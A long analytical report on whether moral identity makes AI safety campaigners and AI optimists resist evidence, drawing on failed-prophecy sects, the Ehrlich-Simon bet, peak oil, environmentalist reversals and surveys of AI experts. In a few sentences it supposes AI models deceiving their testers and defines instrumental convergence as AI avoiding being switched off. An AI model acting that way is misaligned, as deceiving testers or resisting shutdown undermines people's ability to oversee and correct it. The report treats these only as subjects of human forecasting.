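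Anger, contempt and disgust seem to explain the effect. The hostile plan raised these emotions by about a point on a five-point scale, and angrier people moralized more. Once D'Amore and colleagues accounted for emotion, the hostile plan had little or no remaining effect. But they didn't assign people to feel angry, so something else could have raised both the anger and the conviction.

The closest parallel in AI is a developer who reads that protesters plan to intimidate her colleagues. She may start to see building AI as a moral cause, even if she had previously thought of it as an interesting job. Safety campaigners could react in the same way to hostility, such as the political attacks on AI safety groups in 2026. Each side's hostility could strengthen the other's moral conviction without adding any evidence about the danger. But the participants rated how moral the issue was to them,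 so the experiment doesn't show whether anger would also have changed a factual estimate.

### What moral commitment is good for

So far, this report has mostly treated moral attachment to a belief as a source of error. Such attachment also has uses, and the strongest argument for it is that important work might not get done without it.

A shared identity can help keep people involved in a movement. In the 2008 review, injustice and efficacy were weaker predictors of action when the disadvantage was lasting, but identity was just as strong. The review compared different groups of people, so it doesn't prove that identity keeps any one person involved for longer. But it fits Munson's finding that churches gave the anti-abortion movement surprisingly little open support, and pastors rarely mentioned abortion in sermons, yet the movement lasted for decades. AI safety could also need decades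 of effort, with no clear sign of whether it is working.

Moral commitment can also help people accept personal risk. *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021) gives some indication that people who identify with a movement are more willing to act even where the authorities punish protest. As the last section described, people who saw torture as a moral issue were better at holding out against a majority. A researcher who thinks her company is about to release something dangerous may need that kind of stubbornness, because she could lose her job for saying so.

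These benefits could be worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk of catastrophe, but a researcher's moral commitment keeps her estimate at 10%. If she agrees with Irpan that 2% is reason enough to work on the problem, she will do the same work at either figure. A colleague who correctly estimates 5% but lacks her commitment might quit after a year of long hours, and so do less good than she does.

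Her error matters when a decision depends on the exact number. Suppose a long pause in AI development would delay medical treatments, and is worth the delay only if the risk is above 8%. If her estimate is 10%, she will support a pause that the evidence doesn't justify. The reverse can happen too. An engineer whose commitment to curing disease keeps his estimate at 5% when the evidence supports 10% will oppose a pause that would be worth having. Mistakes do more damage when they are made by people who advise on such decisions than by people who only do the research.

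It may be possible to keep most of the benefits without the error. Volunteer lifeboat crews feel a strong duty to go out when someone calls, but they don't need to believe that a drowning is likely on any particular night. A safety researcher could feel a duty to do careful work for as long as the risk is worth worrying about, and still revise her estimate of it as the evidence changes. If the estimate fell almost to zero, she would no longer have a reason to continue and ought to stop.

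Campaigns may find it harder than individuals do to change their minds. In the 2008 review, feeling angry or resentful about an injustice predicted taking part better (0.49) than judging without emotion that one existed (0.34). A message like "the risk is 5% and falling" is unlikely to make anyone angry, so a campaign that reports good news honestly may lose volunteers to one that doesn't.

### Protesters, researchers and forecasters

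Most of this evidence comes from protesters, and only some people in the safety communities protest. Pause campaigners are the most similar to the people studied, since they hold demonstrations, sign petitions and have a clear opponent. But the 2008 review covered disadvantaged groups, such as students or ethnic minorities, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the campaigners and the people who built the AI alike.

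Paid researchers also have a salary as a reason to attend, so their attendance is weaker evidence of their identity. Those who work for AI companies may feel part of two groups that blame each other. Forecasters' reputations depend on being right. Someone whose sense of "we" comes from a forecasting tournament could therefore gain standing by abandoning a bad estimate, while a campaigner might lose it.

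Munson found large differences even within the anti-abortion movement. Those who lobbied legislators, those who blocked clinics, those who counselled pregnant women and those who ran public education seldom worked together, and they had different ideas about what the movement was for. A study of only the people outside the clinics would have described the counsellors poorly, though they were the majority.

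Combining such groups can also hide an effect. Suppose one in ten respondents in a survey of the safety communities is a campaigner who ignores reassuring evidence, while everyone else lowers their estimate of AI risk by 10 percentage points, as they should. The average estimate would still fall by 9 points, and the communities would look almost perfectly open-minded.

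## Case studies of committed groups whose predictions or claims failed

These cases show how people respond when a belief they have already sacrificed a lot for turns out badly, which experiments on recycling and gun control leave out. An experimenter can't ask people to quit their jobs for a forecast and then arrange for it to fail, but a few groups have gone through this on their own, and researchers or journalists recorded what they did next.

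### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The university dismissed him shortly before the predicted flood because he had promoted Martin's teachings too aggressively.

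The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers or sympathisers. They predicted that people who had given up too much to admit a mistake would explain the failure away, then try to recruit others, because winning new believers would reassure them that they had been right. The study became the best-known illustration of cognitive dissonance, Festinger's theory that people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting thoughts and try to reduce the conflict.

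They expected this to follow a failed prophecy only under five conditions, which *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) lists. The believers must be deeply convinced, must have done things that are hard to undo, and must have support from one another. The prediction must be specific and must plainly fail.

On the night of 20 December the followers removed all the metal from their clothes, practised a password and more than once rushed into Martin's back garden to meet a saucer, but none came. Early the next morning Martin wrote down a new message, which said God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The followers had turned away most reporters before the date, but now they telephoned the newspapers. On Christmas Eve they sang carols outside in case the saucers still came.

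In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the three psychologists presented this as proof of their theory. If committed people generally behave this way, the consequences for AI would be worse than the weak hypothesis suggests. Reassuring evidence would make the safety researchers who had sacrificed the most more worried, and alarming evidence would make AI developers more confident.

### What the archives show

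Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines from the 1950s. He concludes that the book's central claims are false and that Festinger and his co-authors knew this.

The theory in *When Prophecy Fails* depended on the group having barely preached before the predicted date of the flood and preached hard after it. Kelly shows that Martin's followers were recruiting all along. The book says that none of the fifty or more editors who received Laughead's first announcement had published it, but *Roundhouse* magazine printed it in September 1954, along with his plans for a book of Martin's teachings. Lillian Laughead was responsible for mailing copies of the messages to flying saucer clubs across the country. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken, who co-wrote the book, noted "a great deal of proselytizing"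 at the house.

*When Prophecy Fails* treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December a man came to sell Martin a cemetery plot, and she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book uses this visit as an example of how little the group preached. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive once, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book uses that visit as an example of vigorous recruitment.

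The researchers also helped cause what they reported. Martin's group took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and added, "I can't afford to doubt," a speech that seems to fit the theory perfectly. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin then brightened up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

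Another observer pretended to receive messages from space. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group. Much of the support a believer found in the room would therefore have come from paid researchers and observers.

Kelly's evidence about what the members believed afterwards is more mixed. The group broke up within weeks, and an observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruitment. Martin became a spiritual teacher under another name, and her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Kelly says that she recanted. But in 1955 she told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, which sounds more like denying a mistake than admitting one. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted either.

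All three continued to believe in messages from aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to this, because their commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly had already argued that only the specific prophecy counts, since Festinger and his colleagues didn't expect disappointed Christian sects to give up Christianity.

Someone who drops a failed date but keeps the wider belief may or may not be reasoning badly. Martin said that the flood and her other teachings came from the same beings, so the failure should have made her doubt all of it. AI forecasts usually work differently. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance of catastrophe over the next 20 years, spread evenly at one percentage point a year. After five years without a catastrophe, 15 of the original 100 percentage points still lie ahead and 5 are gone:

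chance of a catastrophe in the remaining 15 years: 0.15 / 0.95 ≈ 16%

A researcher who still puts the risk at 16% after five years without a catastrophe isn't behaving like Martin. It would be closer to her behavior if the researcher had said in 2026 that catastrophe was nearly certain by 2031, then simply moved the date to 2036.

Kelly's findings don't refute cognitive dissonance theory in general, which rests on many later experiments. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a *Psychology Today* column co-written by the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and reposted by QOSHE, defends the theory on the grounds that it never required stronger belief to follow every failure or to last forever. It also cites a 1975 experiment by Batson in which Christians read an article suggesting that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine later believed more strongly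 in his divinity. However, participants decided for themselves whether to accept the article, so those who did may already have differed from the rest.

Another classic dissonance effect has a mixed record. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes an attempt by many laboratories to repeat a 1983 experiment in which students wrote essays against their own views. In the new version, students argued for higher tuition fees. Their attitudes shifted towards what they had written, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that students with more freedom to refuse should shift further, but they didn't. The explanation given in the column is that even the students with less choice felt fairly free. People seem to adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done, but *When Prophecy Fails* is poor evidence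 that they respond to refutation by believing more.

### Twenty failed dates in Montana

Balch and colleagues studied a better case, a small Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana. They observed it on and off for 16 years. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted that nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980. Members built fallout shelters, wrote to the newspaper and handed out thousands of leaflets. Balch and two students spent the night in the shelters with them.

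This group met all five of Festinger's conditions, and its members did the opposite of what he had predicted. Jensen told them to "Teach as you never have before" and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. Attendance at meetings fell sharply, and the branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded. Nobody left the Missoula group for six months, and the people who left later usually blamed doctrinal disputes or personal quarrels. Those who stayed said that God had been testing them.

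Jensen next announced that Halley's comet would begin to break up over the Earth on 29 April 1986. This time members made almost no preparations, and some said beforehand that Jensen was only human and might be mistaken. The morning after, they went to work as usual. In the 1990s Jensen's deputy, Neal Chase, made 18 more predictions, most about a nuclear bomb in New York. By 1996 the researchers could find only one member who still put much weight on the dates, and he said he would leave if war hadn't come by 2000. A former official of the sect said of the others, "We've been desensitized."

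The two leaders behaved much more as Festinger expected. After each failure they sent out press releases, some to the Vatican and the United Nations, insisting they had been right. Terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in February 1993, three months after one of Chase's dates and without a nuclear weapon. Chase counted the bombing as a success and used a Bible verse to explain the delay. In October 1994 he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

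Most of the sect's members had quietly stopped expecting the predictions to come true, though they kept their faith in Jensen's mission. An outsider who read only the press releases would have thought the whole sect was immune to evidence. The same gap between public statements and members' beliefs could exist in AI, among pessimists or optimists. A well-known pessimist or optimist is publicly tied to a prediction and has an audience that will remember it, while a junior researcher can raise or lower an estimate without anybody noticing.

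Other studies of failed prophecy also don't support the idea that people usually preach harder afterward. Kelly cites work on a Pentecostal group and on Jehovah's Witnesses, in which recruitment stayed flat or fell. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that collapse is the most common outcome. Scholars had studied the groups that were still around, and so came to think that most groups survive. But of five cases that one influential review used to show survival, two groups had disintegrated immediately and another had lost many members.

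The collapse of a group doesn't show that its members changed their minds, because people can leave and keep believing on their own. But it does remove the social support that Festinger thought they needed. Kelly also found that groups do better when they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on a leader's private revelations. This may be because members can then blame the interpretation and keep the source. A forecaster who says that the theory is sound and only the timing was off defends the theory in the same way. The forecaster may be right, but the explanation gets less convincing each time it is used.

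### The bet on five metals

Secular forecasts about resources come with data, whereas religious prophecies usually come from a source that outsiders can't check, so the forecasts ought to be easier to give up.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He also expected growing populations to use up the world's resources and raise their prices. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would push prices down, and challenged Ehrlich to a bet. They bet on the prices of copper, chrome, nickel, tin and tungsten (Marketplace, 2025). Ehrlich would win if these were higher in September 1990 than in September 1980, after adjusting for inflation.

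Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and worked out how much of each they could buy for $200, according to a newspaper column by Meadows, an environmentalist herself. The basket cost $1,000 in 1980. By 1990 the inflation-adjusted price of every metal had fallen, and the basket had lost about 58% of its value. Ehrlich paid Simon the difference, $576.07.

Paul Ehrlich lost his bet with Julian Simon over metal prices in 1990, but he didn't change his mind about scarcity. In 2009 he and his wife Anne wrote that the most serious flaw in *The Population Bomb* may have been its optimism about the future. Losing the bet did him no obvious professional harm. In the same year he lost, he received a MacArthur fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, a leading award in ecology. Few of his colleagues seem to have thought the bet settled anything, so they didn't have to choose between expelling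 him and changing their own views.

They had a point. The economics website Econlib describes a 2024 analysis by Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at Our World in Data, who replayed the bet over other decades. Prices swung so much that Simon would have won in some decades and Ehrlich in others. So suppose someone in 1980 was 80% sure that resources were running out, which is odds of 4 to 1. She thought that metal prices would fall over a decade 35% of the time if she was right and 60% of the time if she was wrong. Then:

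odds after losing the bet: 4 × 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 2.3, a probability of 70%

She should have lowered her estimate noticeably, but could reasonably still have believed that Simon was probably wrong. Ehrlich could also be excused for keeping his general view after one bad decade, but the mass starvation he had forecast for the 1970s hadn't happened either, and his later remarks show no sign that the two failures together made him less sure.

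Simon also avoided a test when he refused a new set of bets that Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered him. *Truth Serum*, a blog post about these offers, quotes him as wanting to bet on "measures of actual welfare, rather than intermediate conditions". He suggested life expectancy and food supply, among others, and would have won on those. His reason was good if the dispute was about whether people's lives would get worse, but each side wanted to bet on measures it expected to win on. Similarly, an AI safety researcher might offer to bet that new models will deceive their testers, and an optimist might offer to bet that nobody will die. Both could win, and neither would then have much reason to change their mind.

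### Peak oil

Peak oil is the idea that oil production will soon reach a maximum and then decline for good. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that production in the United States would peak between about 1965 and 1970, and it did peak in 1970. In the 2000s a movement grew up around the claim that the world's peak was close. Many of its members expected the economy, or industrial civilisation, to collapse afterwards.

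Matthew Schneider-Mayerson surveyed more than 1,500 believers in peak oil for his book *Peak Oil* (2015). He found that many had changed how they lived to prepare for the decline in oil, but the belief seldom led them into organised politics. In this they were more like the people of Missoula with their shelters than like the AI safety communities. They had still made commitments that would be embarrassing to undo.

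Then American companies learned to extract oil from shale. US crude production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to over 12 million in 2019, well above the supposedly final peak of 1970. The Oil Drum, the movement's main website, stopped publishing new articles in 2013.

In 2005 the banker Matthew Simmons, a prominent believer in peak oil, bet the journalist John Tierney that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars. Rita Simon, the widow of the economist Julian Simon, took part of Tierney's side. The actual average was about $71. Simmons died in August 2010, before the result was final, so nobody can know whether he would have changed his mind. His colleagues paid the bet.

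In July 2012 George Monbiot, a British environmental columnist, wrote in the *Guardian* that "we were wrong on peak oil", after reading a new report that forecast a large rise in supply. He still wanted people to burn less oil, but now because there was enough of it to ruin the climate rather than because it was running out. He gave up one argument among several and kept his cause, his readers and most of his allies.

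Other believers said that they had been talking about conventional oil, which excludes shale, and that its production had barely grown since 2005. For some of them this was true, though others may have invented the excuse afterwards. The 1998 article that did most to launch the movement, by the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, was explicitly about conventional oil. But they were still wrong about what mattered to everyone else, which was whether there would be enough oil from any source. Their defence shows why it helps to write down both the forecast and the harm expected to follow from it. An AI safety researcher might correctly predict that models will learn to deceive people but be wrong that this leads to disaster.

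Nobody seems to have gone back to Schneider-Mayerson's 1,500 believers to ask what they think now. The movement shrank, but that could be because most members changed their minds, lost interest, or started worrying about the climate instead while still expecting oil to run short.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Mark Lynas is probably the best-known environmentalist to have changed sides. In the 1990s he helped destroy trial plots of genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain. In January 2013 he apologised for this at the Oxford Farming Conference. He explained that he had spent years defending climate science in his writing against people who ignored it, and that critics had then pointed out that he was ignoring the science on GM crops. He looked into it and found that many of his beliefs about them were false.

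Lynas's moral identity seems to have helped him change his mind. He saw himself as someone who stood up for scientific evidence, and that became difficult to reconcile with opposing GM crops. Ståhl and colleagues suggested this process for people who moralize rationality, although this is Lynas's own account of his motives, given after the event. The change also took a long time, as he had been reading climate science for a decade before he applied the same standard to crops.

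Lynas lost more than Monbiot did. Former allies called him a traitor, and he has described losing friends. He also gained a new audience among scientists and farmers, and later worked with a group at Cornell University that promotes agricultural biotechnology. This mix of losses and gains makes his case hard to interpret. A sceptic could say that he swapped one group's approval for another's, and would suspect the same of any AI safety researcher who became an optimist and then took a job at an AI company. The movement he left didn't change its position. Greenpeace kept campaigning against GM crops even after more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter in 2016 asking it to stop, and in particular to stop opposing golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A.

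In May 2022 the Finnish Greens' party conference voted for a programme that supported nuclear power as a way to cut emissions, although the party had twice left the government over new reactors. It left in 2002 because the government approved one, and in 2014 because of another, which a Russian state company was to supply. Giving up ministries is the kind of sacrifice that is supposed to lock people into a position. A group within the party that promotes science and technology had argued for the change for years, and members who changed their minds didn't have to leave.

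The German Greens grew out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s and, unlike the Finnish Greens, did not come to support nuclear power. They were in government when Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Opposing nuclear power was part of the reason the party existed, whereas for the Finnish Greens it was one policy among others. This suggests that a belief's role in a group may matter more than how much the group has already given up for it. But these are only two parties in two countries, and Germany had also had a bigger and angrier fight over nuclear power for forty years.

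A group that didn't reverse its position wasn't necessarily stubborn. Whether to build reactors depends partly on their cost, what to do with the waste and how much risk people should accept, so a German Green could know all the facts and still oppose them. The evidence on whether GM food is dangerous to eat is much more one-sided, because large scientific reviews have found no greater risk than from other food. Even so, someone can object to patents or the power of seed companies without believing anything false.

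### Experiments on committed groups

Separating the effect of moral identity from everything else that was going on in these cases would take experiments. Vegans would be good people to study. *Ideological resistance to veg\*n advocacy* describes research showing that vegetarians and vegans ("veg\*ns") tend to see their diet as an important part of who they are and of their moral identity. They make up only about 2–10% of the population in Western countries. Many of them also hold factual beliefs that evidence could count against, for example about health.

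*When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021) addresses a related question. In two studies with 621 people, members of the public were told that a researcher had a personal reason for studying veganism or LGBTQ issues. People who were favourable to the topic then trusted the researcher more and found the research more credible, while people who were unfavourable trusted the researcher less. The studies did not test whether vegans would change their minds.

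The result suggests a problem for anyone in AI who has made a sacrifice for the cause. If it carries over, a worried reader will take a safety researcher's commitment as a reason to believe her, and a sceptical reader will take it as a reason not to. They will then weigh her findings differently as evidence before reading her methods. The conversion of someone like Lynas may likewise impress mostly the people who already agreed with his new position.

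*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the wider research and suggests that the best predictor of motivated reasoning is how central an attitude is to a person's sense of self, though this needs more testing. Motivated reasoning is most common where the evidence is ambiguous, and some research suggests that people reach a tipping point when so much contrary evidence has accumulated that keeping the belief becomes implausible. That fits the Missoula group, which saw a prediction clearly fail in 1980 and then others fail one after another. Evidence on AI risk is rarely as clear as a predicted event not happening on its date.

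Hutmacher and colleagues also discuss a problem in Kahan's experiments, the difficulty of separating people's wishes from their prior beliefs. A 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto made some progress by asking participants separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then judged the quality of an invented study of the policy, and only some of them knew its result. Both their beliefs and their wishes biased their judgements. The same design would suit AI safety researchers well, because it asks them to rate a study's methods before they learn whether its result is reassuring.

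### Which cases people remember

Lynas is famous for completely reversing his position in a public speech, and Ehrlich for not reversing his. Journalists are unlikely to write about someone who believed in peak oil in 2006, thought about it less each year and now considers it mostly mistaken, because that person has no story to tell.

Relying on a group's most vocal members can badly misrepresent how the group responded to a failed forecast. Suppose a movement has 1,000 members when its forecast fails. Twenty loudly insist they were right, five publicly renounce the belief, 600 quietly lower their estimates, and 375 don't change their views. A historian who works from newspapers will find only the 25 vocal members and conclude that four in five believers didn't change their minds, when 605 of the 1,000, or about three in five, did.

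Kelly points out that groups which collapse quickly leave few records, which hides members who may have changed their minds. A group that shrinks slowly can create the opposite bias. Its members may all have left still convinced, as in the exit effect, so the group's end looks like a change of mind when it wasn't one. The selection of cases here is also biased, since each concerns a forecast or claim that most experts now think was wrong. Committed people who ignored early reassurance and turned out to be right would have looked just as stubborn at the time.

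To avoid these problems, a researcher would have to choose whom to study before the outcome was known. They could follow everyone who had signed an open letter about AI by a certain date, or everyone who had signed one against new regulation.

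## Surveys and first-hand accounts: is belief in AI risk held as a moral identity?

No known survey asks AI safety researchers or campaigners whether they see believing in AI risk as part of being a good person. The closest survey asked the American public about a different belief. The other evidence comes from studies of why experts disagree and from accounts of the AI safety communities by members, former members and critics.

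### Moral opposition to everyday AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, reports four studies on why some people refuse to use AI even when it would help them. The first looked for moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. There were 69,890 headlines, according to a team member's summary reposted on Marginal Revolution as *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. Headlines about AI were about as moralized as those about GM food and vaccines, or slightly more so, and the moralization of AI headlines rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

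The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses of AI such as art, legal tools, chatbots and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists treat as signs of a moral motive. They said that they would object whatever the benefits and risks (consequence insensitivity), that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere. These absolute opponents therefore made up between 3% and 6% of the public where opposition was lowest, and between 22% and 44% where it was highest. In an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Inzlicht calls the people who moralize AI a loud minority.

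People who objected to one use tended to object to the others. A statistical model with a single underlying attitude fitted the answers best. The team concluded that opponents have a general moral feeling about AI rather than a separate view of the risks and benefits of each use. But someone who distrusts technology companies, or thinks AI makes too many mistakes, would also object to several uses.

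In the last study, the team invited participants back 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. The delay shows that the attitude came before the behaviour, although people who disliked AI for practical reasons at the start may have just kept disliking it.

None of this measures belief in a catastrophe. An illustrator can think AI art is theft and find talk of extinction ridiculous, and a safety researcher who fears extinction may use a chatbot all day. One commenter on the LessWrong post *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* expected any public outrage to focus on the misuse of narrow AI systems, which the commenter thought was "not where most of the danger actually lies".

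### Would you still object if it were safe?

Researchers have disputed the consequence question before. In 2016 Scott, Inbar and Rozin reported that 64% of a sample of Americans opposed GM food, and that 71% of those opponents, or 45% of the whole sample, wanted it banned no matter what the risks and benefits were. Yoel Inbar also co-wrote the AI preprint. Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged the GM research in a series of papers beginning in 2017. One objection to it is that people who say they would oppose GM food even if it were safe may not accept that it could be safe.

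Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI companions are harmless, which is odds of 1 to 19. A survey asks whether she would still object if research proved them harmless. She imagines the research, suspects that the companies would pay for it, and gives it a likelihood ratio of only 4:

odds that AI companions are harmless: 1/19 × 4 = 4/19, a probability of 17%

She still thinks the companions probably do harm, so she says she would object. The researchers would then count her as insensitive to consequences, even though consequences are all she cares about. Strictly speaking, she hasn't answered the question, because the researchers asked her to assume the companions were harmless, but people often find it hard to assume something they think is false.

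The team also found that people who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. Marginal Revolution's summary treats these reasons as a cover for gut feeling: "You're watching someone feel." That may be right, but people with real practical worries would also give practical reasons. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could first ask people how likely they think it is that AI companions are harmless, then see whether those who think it's possible are more willing to change their minds.

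The researchers also have their own view of AI. Inzlicht describes it as "normal technology" despite the hype and doom in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026). Their view doesn't make the data wrong, but someone who thinks the objections are weak will find it easier to believe that people don't hold them for the reasons they give.

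The consequence question would work badly in the safety communities for another reason. Someone who objects to advanced AI only because it might kill everyone should say she would drop the objection if it were safe. That answer would make her look open-minded even if she defended her estimate of the risk against all evidence.

### What experts know about the arguments

People can disagree about AI risk because some of them don't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and got 111 responses. Only 21% of respondents knew at least fairly well what instrumental convergence is: the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Another 63%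 had never heard of it or knew only the name.

Respondents who knew more about safety research tended to worry more. Scalable oversight, one area of this research, is about how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this area well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

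The survey gives only weak support for this. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety. The few safety researchers in the sample could be producing much of the correlation. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. There were probably seven safety researchers, since seven people could produce every average Field reports for the group. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

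Field also had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or technology in general, and their views hardly changed. If ignorance were the main problem, one would expect some change, though a single passage can teach only a little.

The survey also found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% (77 + 43 − 100) agreed with both. This overlap fits the earlier distinction between how likely a disaster is and how much effort it deserves. These people may think, like Irpan, that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention.

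Field describes two worldviews, one in which AI is a tool people can control and another in which it is an agent they can't control. The beliefs in each tend to go together, but that doesn't make them part of anyone's identity, since a person who thinks of AI as a tool will naturally also think that people can switch it off. The survey had no question about whether respondents would be ashamed to change their minds.

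### Arguments on a podcast

Worried people and optimists might also disagree because they want different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested this on interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and company heads. They used several language models to split what guests said about AI between 2018 and early 2026 into conclusions and their premises. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

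The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. The second column of figures shows the expected values if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
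|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. About a third of the guests' disagreements about AI companions were over values. That is more than expected, but there were too few disagreements on this topic to rule out chance.

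Speakers often don't state their values, which could make disagreements about values hard to find. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left out. The models supplied over 40% of the value premises this way, so the study didn't leave out unstated values entirely, although the models may have guessed some of them wrongly.

The study makes it less likely that optimists and pessimists are really arguing about whether extinction would be bad. But it can't show whether moral identity affects their estimates, because such an effect would mostly appear as disagreement about causes and forecasts. In Kahan's gun experiment, both sides presumably wanted less crime, but their politics affected whether they thought a ban had reduced it. Similarly, a pessimist who felt that a good person must fear AI would still argue about how AI systems will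 behave. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that what people say may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions.

They also warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts could "harden into conflicts of identity and value". If that happened, evidence that might settle them today would no longer do so.

### What members say about labels, friends and money

Some members of the effective altruism movement saw early on the danger of turning their conclusions into an identity. In "Effective altruism is a question (not an ideology)", published in 2014, Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, argued that effective altruism is the question of how to do the most good, and that the causes its members support are only their best guesses at an answer. She was also uneasy about people calling themselves "effective altruists". On this view, someone who gives up AI safety because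 of new evidence is following the movement's principles.

Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, gave more general advice in "Keep Your Identity Small" (2009). He thought arguments about politics and religion go badly because people treat their positions as part of who they are. "The more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you," he wrote. He said "scientist" might be a safe label, since it doesn't commit anyone to a particular belief. By that standard "effective altruist" is safer than "doomer", if people use it as Toner hoped. Both essays describe an ideal without showing how many people live up to it.

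Aelerinya's account comes closest to describing a moral identity, since it connects the belief with sacrifice and meaning, while Irpan's is nearly the opposite. Both do safety work, so a survey that covered only people's jobs would not distinguish between them.

The best evidence about friendship and status concerns Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong. According to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), he describes his role as that of a "village priest". In 2011 he invited 19 friends to a New York apartment for a ceremony about humanity's past and future, which grew into an annual event called Secular Solstice. Nearly 500 people attended the Berkeley Solstice in December 2025, which had a live band and a choir of 28. At its darkest moment the organiser said, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." By then Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe at over 50%.

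Someone who stopped believing in the danger could still go to Solstice, but might feel out of place while everyone else mourned the future. That could make the belief harder to give up, for the reasons Williams and Funkhouser give. Mourning together could also make life easier for people with good reasons to be frightened. The ceremony alone doesn't show which of these effects it has. The 500 people in one city are also a small part of a movement that Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, estimates at tens of thousands of people, many of whom have nothing to do with AI.

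Money can pull members towards or away from belief in AI risk. Duncan reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity vested, and so gave it up. It is hard to explain this as greed, though having given up so much for his belief might now make it harder for him to drop it. Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety work, stands to make a fortune if Anthropic sells shares to the public. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, quotes him as saying that he invests "because I'm terrified AI will kill us all". Tallinn would make the same profit if he thought AI was perfectly safe, so the shares alone don't give him a reason to exaggerate the danger.

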